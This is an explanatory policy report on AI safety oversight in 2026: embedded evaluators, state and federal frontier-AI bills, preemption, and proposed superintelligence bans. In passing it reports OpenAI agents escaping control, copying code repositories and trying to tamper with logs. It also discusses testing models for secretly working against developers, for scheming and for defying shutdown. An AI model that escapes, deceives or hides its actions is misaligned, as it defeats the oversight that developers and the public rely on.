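In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it for the work, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses, but Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group.

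Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks stronger. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR staff will get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, but not to user data, legal matters or the design of the models. Anthropic can ask METR to black out information in a few categories fixed in advance but cannot stop it from publishing. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

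OpenAI's programme had a difficult start. In October the company dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

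- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after its main training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

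These questions concern safety, which the Illinois audit mostly leaves out. But researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but also finds that the access falls short of Altman's pledge.

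The Hugging Face case suggests why informal conversations matter. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June, and an evaluator who could talk freely with them might have heard about the signs before the attack. An auditor who visits once a year to read documents would probably have learned of them much later.

The voluntary programmes started more than a year before Illinois's audits begin and go deeper, but a company can narrow or end them at any time. Illinois's audits will cover every large developer, including those that have made no voluntary commitments. A company could combine the two, because its legal framework must already explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If Anthropic wrote METR's terms into its framework, California could fine it for breaking them, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would have to check whether it had kept them.

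### Cost, scarce auditors and false assurance

Nobody has published a reliable price for an Illinois audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the register would cost the state an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The expense to developers is easy to defend, since even a $5 million audit would take less than 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The fine is a bigger problem, because if an audit costs more than $1 million, a developer would save money by skipping its first one and paying the maximum penalty, though it would have to explain itself to customers.

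Finding enough auditors may be harder. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a few small outside evaluators, mostly nonprofits, and one of them, METR, is already committed to both companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Illinois gives the field until 2028 and lets audit firms hire specialists on contract, so a large accounting firm could do the work with a few outside experts. That would probably be enough to check compliance, but it would not produce many people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

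The remaining worry is that the public will take a clean audit as proof that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make test results meaningful outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. AB 1405's requirement that auditors state what they could not assess is a sensible response, but it helps only if people read that part of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from disclosure to independent verification. That is accurate if "verification" means checking the company's compliance, since Illinois leaves the company to judge whether its model is safe.

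## Congress and the White House: blocking state rules or writing national ones, 2025 to 2026

While California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws, opponents of state regulation tried to override them in Washington. The Senate refused in July 2025. President Trump then turned to executive orders and agency statements, which can pressure a state but can't cancel its statutes. Members of Congress have since drafted national safety rules, and much of the argument is about whether states could still go further.

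### How federal law overrides state law

The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. Federal law includes statutes, treaties and the regulations that agencies issue under authority from Congress. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that forbids states to regulate a subject. Without such a clause, a court can still find that a federal statute overrides a state one if nobody could obey both, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if Congress regulated the whole field, leaving no room for state rules.

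A state law can differ from a federal one without conflicting with it. If Congress required developers to report an incident within 72 hours, California's 15-day limit could stand, since a company that reported within 72 hours would obey both. Congress can also choose floor preemption, which overrides weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place.

An executive order binds people outside the government only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power, and Congress has passed no law barring states from regulating AI. Trump can therefore order government lawyers to challenge a state's AI statute, but a judge has to decide whether the statute conflicts with federal law, and the state can normally enforce it in the meantime. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, according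 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### A failed moratorium, then pressure on the states

In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a form of express preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

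Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband fund meant for purposes other than building networks. A state that loses this money still has its law, so the condition works only if the legislature would rather have the money.

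On 20 March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. According to the draft, a law like Colorado's AI Act is impliedly preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts can find implied preemption, but a policy statement gives only the agency's view, which a judge may reject. The theory would also be harder to apply to SB 53, because Congress has not passed a safety statute for frontier models that it could conflict with.

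No court has ruled on these arguments in a case about a frontier safety law. The closest case concerned Colorado's 2024 act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, based on giving people notice, on 14 May 2026. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

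In Utah the administration helped stop a state bill with a letter instead of a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill much like SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and a 15-day limit for reporting incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois, which has a Democratic governor, passed a stricter law that summer, so this kind of pressure seems to work mainly on the president's own party.

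### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main attempt to write a national statute is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must meet that tier's duties and those of any tier below it.

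| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
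| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Have a licensed outside body assess whether the safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The spending test is meant to catch companies with many investors but few customers, which SB 53 mostly misses. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, predicts that the bill will reveal what Ilya Sutskever's secretive company Safe Superintelligence has been doing. It may not, because a company has to meet both the spending test and a revenue test. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier unless interest on its investors' money counts as revenue, which the bill doesn't define.

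A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to amend the act to cover those models.

The definition of an incident is much better than the states'. Illegitimate access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would both be reportable even if nobody got hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours, whether or not its agents had been deceptive. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer decide entirely for themselves what to promise.

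For the largest developers, the outside body would have to judge safety as well as compliance, by assessing whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $100 billion. Estimates of both could be wildly wrong, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk, but at least someone outside the company would have to compare the two.

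The developer still chooses this assessor. To get a licence, the assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to check earlier findings, which resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't require random checks.

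### Power to stop a model

Most breaches would cost the developer up to $1 million a day, and a judge could order it to comply. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the incident reports and could sue under the federal act themselves.

The bill's strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, about 7% of the daily revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year. Anyone who wilfully violates an order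 could go to prison for up to ten years.

No American official had such a power when OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The secretary might not have been able to use it then, because the bill keeps SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and requires the risk to be present or impending. The secretary could have pointed to the scale of the attack, and OpenAI would have answered that copying four code repositories caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

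The bill also makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from improvised orders by other agencies. But if the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president appoints, chooses not to act, no other federal agency can restrict a model for that reason.

### From a three-year freeze to a floor

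The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have blocked state laws related to AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper thought this could override all three state frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing this preemption. They warned that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of its preemption clause.

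Over the next seven weeks the sponsors narrowed the clause and shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. Section 9(b) of the July bill bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The new clause covers fewer subjects than the one in the draft, but it has no end date.

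States would keep a good deal of power outside those three areas. They could still apply general laws, such as the ones Bonta used to sue OpenAI, and protect children from harmful chatbots. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the list of three areas doesn't mention whistleblowers. It doesn't mention bans on releasing unsafe models either, so on its face the bill would let California revive that ban, the strictest provision of SB 1047, while stopping the state from asking developers to publish more about their tests. A developer would surely argue that such a ban conflicts with the rest of the act.

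On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Building models this way is the first step of the control argument, and none of the state laws has a rule aimed specifically at it. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

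### Illinois's audit under both versions

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027. Illinois's yearly audits are due to begin in January 2028, and auditing is one of the three areas in Section 9(b). Whether Illinois could still require them would depend on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define.

If "new" means "passed after the federal act", Illinois's 2026 law remains enforceable. If it means "additional to what the federal act requires", Illinois can't enforce any part of its audit requirement that goes beyond the federal act. A developer would argue for the second meaning and could cite the sponsors, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law, SB 53 and RAISE as the kind of statute the clause targets. Even under the first meaning, a developer might claim that a duty that starts in 2028 is new.

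The result matters most for a company that counts as large under Illinois's rules but not under the federal bill. For example, two companies might both have trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations. One has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years, while the other has $50 billion in revenue and has spent $30 billion.

| | Original clause, if "new" means "additional" | Floor preemption |
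|---|---|---|
| Company with $600 million in revenue | No required audit, because it falls below the federal spending test | Illinois's audit |
| Company with $50 billion in revenue | Federal audit and safety assessment | Federal audit and safety assessment, and perhaps Illinois's audit too |

Whether Illinois can still require its own audit depends on how a court compares the state law with the federal act. Illinois's audit covers more documents, including the company's transparency reports and its confidential summaries on internal use. The federal auditor checks only the safety framework but has a right of access to staff and systems. If the court compared the laws duty by duty, Illinois could keep the parts of its audit that go further. If it compared them as a whole, the federal act would probably count as more protective of the public, and Illinois's audit would no longer apply to that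 company. Trahan could prevent years of litigation by specifying in the final text which comparison applies and who makes it.

### A second House plan, and Anthropic's own

On the day Trahan released her summary, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wants Utah and other states to have room for safeguards of their own, so support for a floor is not confined to Democrats. The three were still asking for advice on the wording. (Senator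 Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same short name, built around testing led by a federal standards agency.)

Anthropic had meanwhile shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of casualties or damage above SB 53's thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. That would be safer if the danger were hours away, but the company would risk having its model halted unnecessarily.

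Dario Amodei went further on 30 November and outlined possible legislation. It included risk assessments before companies train advanced models, government authority to block unsafe ones, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar, who has co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, replied that slowing down was not enough.

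### One national rule or several

The industry's main argument is that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

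About $561 billion of that is tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind. Frontier safety laws are a much weaker example of the problem because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and the same compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, which small businesses don't reach when training models. A developer can also meet all three states' reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest.

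A better argument for a national rule is that developers don't train separate models for Illinois and Texas, so the strictest large state in effect regulates the whole country, including people who can't vote there. This problem would become more serious if a state went beyond requiring audits and blocked a model's release.

Defenders of state law answer that Congress has had years to act and has not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and every important part of the FRONTIER Act's lower tiers comes from a state bill. He said of the June draft's three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, even though his own Utah bill dealt with them. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and thinks courts could then settle any direct conflicts.

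A federal floor keeps the states' ability to respond first but allows some duplication. That burden looks small when the laws bind perhaps a dozen very rich companies. A federal ceiling would be easier to defend if Congress could be relied on to update it.

### The White House accord and Executive Order 14434

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

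Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency can fine a company for ignoring it. In *United States*, Tam groups it with the administration's other voluntary, industry-led safeguards. An external auditor under the accord might do the same work as one in Illinois, but a company could dismiss the auditor without breaking any law. The accord's legal value is indirect, because a company that falsely claimed to follow it could face a deception claim.

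Executive Order 14434 has the same date. By itself, it can direct federal agencies but not private developers. An official definition of "super intelligence" was due in late November. It could shape later bills but would require nothing of companies until a statute, regulation or contract used it.

### After the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat.

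In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and water use, so the poll doesn't show that most voters were worried about superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the election result.

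A Democratic majority makes a ceiling on state law less likely, but it can't pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join even if every Democrat agreed. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a bare moratorium on state rules in 2025, but opposing a freeze is easier than voting for a federal power to shut down a company's model. Wiblin suggests that supporters could start with popular measures such as mandatory incident reporting, or attach provisions to bills that Congress has to pass.

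As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute set safety rules for frontier models or overrode the state safety statutes. If both houses do not pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse, and Trahan would have to introduce her revised version as a new bill. States may legislate sooner. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans in November, giving them 30, and won full control of government in six more states.

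## Bills to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

The FRONTIER Act would let companies build increasingly capable models unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent danger. Some members of Congress would rather make superintelligence illegal. They have to define superintelligence, which does not yet exist, precisely enough for a jury to decide whether someone has built it.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

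Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill defines superintelligence and would require the government to prepare for it, but would not ban it.

The Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department any information it requested, including details of a model's training and design. According to the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy such a model without meeting these duties, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for an entire violation at $1 million.

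The bill makes deployment conditional on taking part in the programme and supplying information, and a developer could meet both conditions even if its model did badly in the tests. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, overstated this requirement by describing it as a duty to get approval before deployment. Its concern about the programme's other task was better founded. The programme would also judge whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend responses, possibly including nationalisation.

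The programme would also collect data on loss of control and on "scheming behavior", such as a model hiding what it can do, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Neither house has passed the bill.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

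In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

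The same month, the institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said developers should either wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe, so it is good evidence of support for the Statement but weaker evidence of support for a permanent ban in law.

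In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a London campaign group, 60% of British respondents wanted to outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI. The wording matters here too, because some respondents may have pictured a machine that could take over the world and others a chatbot slightly cleverer than they are. Campaigners commissioned both surveys, and a question that mentioned new medicines or China might get a different answer.

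### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

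Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September. Its two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on the most capable ordinary models.

The ban covers developing and deploying superintelligence. The pause covers "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, a licensing requirement that SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all left out. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before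 releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

The condition for ending the pause could be slow to meet and open to political manipulation. New York's AI office, set up under a law signed in December 2025, hired its first full-time employee about nine months later, and a cabinet department would take far more work to set up. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could quickly fill them with people who would write lenient rules.

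The penalties are the harshest in any of these bills. A person who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with ten years for defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

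The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using tools such as export controls to stop others from building it. The new department and the State Department would work together on the agreements.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act on the same danger, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill because it prefers a "more measured approach".

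The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress and will lapse in January 2027, but the idea will probably return. In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded that Congress must pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

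### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The earlier version appears in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Text | What a system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
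| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Match or exceed humans in most domains or tasks, work on its own for long periods, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | Match or exceed humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, **or** disempower humanity |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September | Exceed humans across most domains or tasks, **or** destroy or disempower humanity |

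The September change was an improvement. A model that merely matched people at law, programming, translation and chemistry would arguably have met the first version, and some companies already sell something close to that. The introduced version requires a system to be better than people at most things, but it still does not specify which people. Outperforming an average adult across most domains is much easier than outperforming the best specialist in each, which is roughly the standard used by Bostrom and the Statement.

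The ability to destroy or disempower humanity is a separate test, which a system can meet without having a broad range of abilities. For example, a system that could plan and carry out a lethal pandemic would be illegal even if it were bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

Casar also stressed what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In their release, the sponsors add AI that replaces people in developing new AI. They want the department to supervise the removal of abilities such as defying a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

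### Three models the bill would have to classify

A model that is superhuman only at mathematics is no longer far-fetched. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that an unreleased version of Claude recently improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Such a model would not be superintelligence under any definition in the table, because it would not exceed people across most domains. A prosecutor might rely on the word "tasks", since mathematics alone contains thousands of them, but a judge would be unlikely to accept that mathematics makes up most of human thought. The developer would still have to stop work on the model if its training took 10²⁵ operations or more.

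A current frontier model that shows one precursor is harder to classify. Deception is one precursor, and almost any capable chatbot can mislead someone if a user asks it to bluff at poker. OpenAI's agents went further in July, when they tried to tamper with logs. Such a model would not be superintelligence, so its legal status depends on what the bill requires when a precursor appears. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display one. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and the release describes removing dangerous capabilities under supervision. If a precursor alone made a model illegal, the bill would outlaw most of today's leading chatbots. The more workable reading is that the department steps in when a model shows a precursor and can then order changes.

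The last case is a weak model trained with a great deal of computing. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on poor data, and the result is worse than a free chatbot. Nobody would call it superintelligence, but the pause would apply because it depends on the number of operations used in training, whatever the model can do. The EU lets a company in this position contest the EU threshold, and a sensible amendment would let companies contest the pause in the same way.

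The opposite error, missing a dangerous model, matters more for safety. A small model distilled from a large one could be more dangerous than the company's failed model yet fall below 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would miss it. The ban has no compute threshold and would not miss it, but the ban applies only once somebody is developing a superintelligence. The bill instructs the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it finds. Under the bill's second test, the department might start trying to destroy a system only after the system was able to disempower humanity. Most of the practical protection would therefore have to come from the pause and the precursors.

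### How many models are above the line

The figure of 10²⁵ operations is the EU's threshold and a tenth of the one in the American state laws. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which anyone can download for free.

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop development of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold above which Europe requires paperwork, testing and supervision. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, which is true because the great majority of AI systems use far less computing. But it would halt the next model at every leading laboratory and at many companies well behind them. The sponsors describe a pause on development, so models already on sale could presumably stay on sale. It is less clear whether a hospital could adapt Llama to read its own records, because the adapted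 model would still have taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

A higher threshold would be easier to defend as a way to identify the most advanced models, but the low one makes more sense if the aim is to pause the whole field.

### A treaty with a lower limit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, think even a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is too high. In November 2025, the institute's Aaron Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

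The countries would verify this by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI processor, would have to be in a facility open to monitoring. Groups up to that size could stay outside because they would take years to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴ operations. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶), or about 62 million seconds. That is two years, and in practice it would take longer. They could reach 10²² in about a week, so someone could still cheat with many small hidden groups. The draft also provides for inspections and intelligence gathering.

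The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, since a discovery that cut the computing needed by a factor of a hundred would make the limits useless. This is the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count the chips in a warehouse but can't easily find an algorithm written in a notebook. An American law that stopped people publishing such research would also face a challenge under the constitutional right to free speech.

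Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not exist. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the United States stop first and then ask other countries to join, whereas the treaty would have the main rivals stop together, with the ability to check on one another from the start.

### The British campaign

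ControlAI has pursued a more modest goal in Britain. In its statement, it says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The government had not introduced a bill to do this by September 2026. Signatures from members of several parties show that the subject is respectable in Parliament, but they don't commit anyone to a specific text, so a member who wants yearly safety tests and one who wants a complete ban can both sign. The American sponsors have far fewer allies, but those allies have endorsed a specific prohibition.

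### If other countries carry on

Opponents most often object that a ban would stop only those who obey it. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said there was "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep advancing if the United States slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

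This objection has some historical support. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against such weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviets secretly went on making the weapons for years.

Sanders and Casar answer that their bill would make an international agreement official policy, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate one with China's president, Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. These replies are sound but incomplete, because the bill's pause could take effect before there is a treaty.

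Supporters have a better answer, that no country wins the race if nobody can control superintelligence. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, puts the chance of losing control in the next few decades "way above 50%" if development continues unchecked, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. For someone who accepts that figure, a Chinese superintelligence and an American one are about equally bad. Trump's argument assumes that the country that builds superintelligence will be able to control it.

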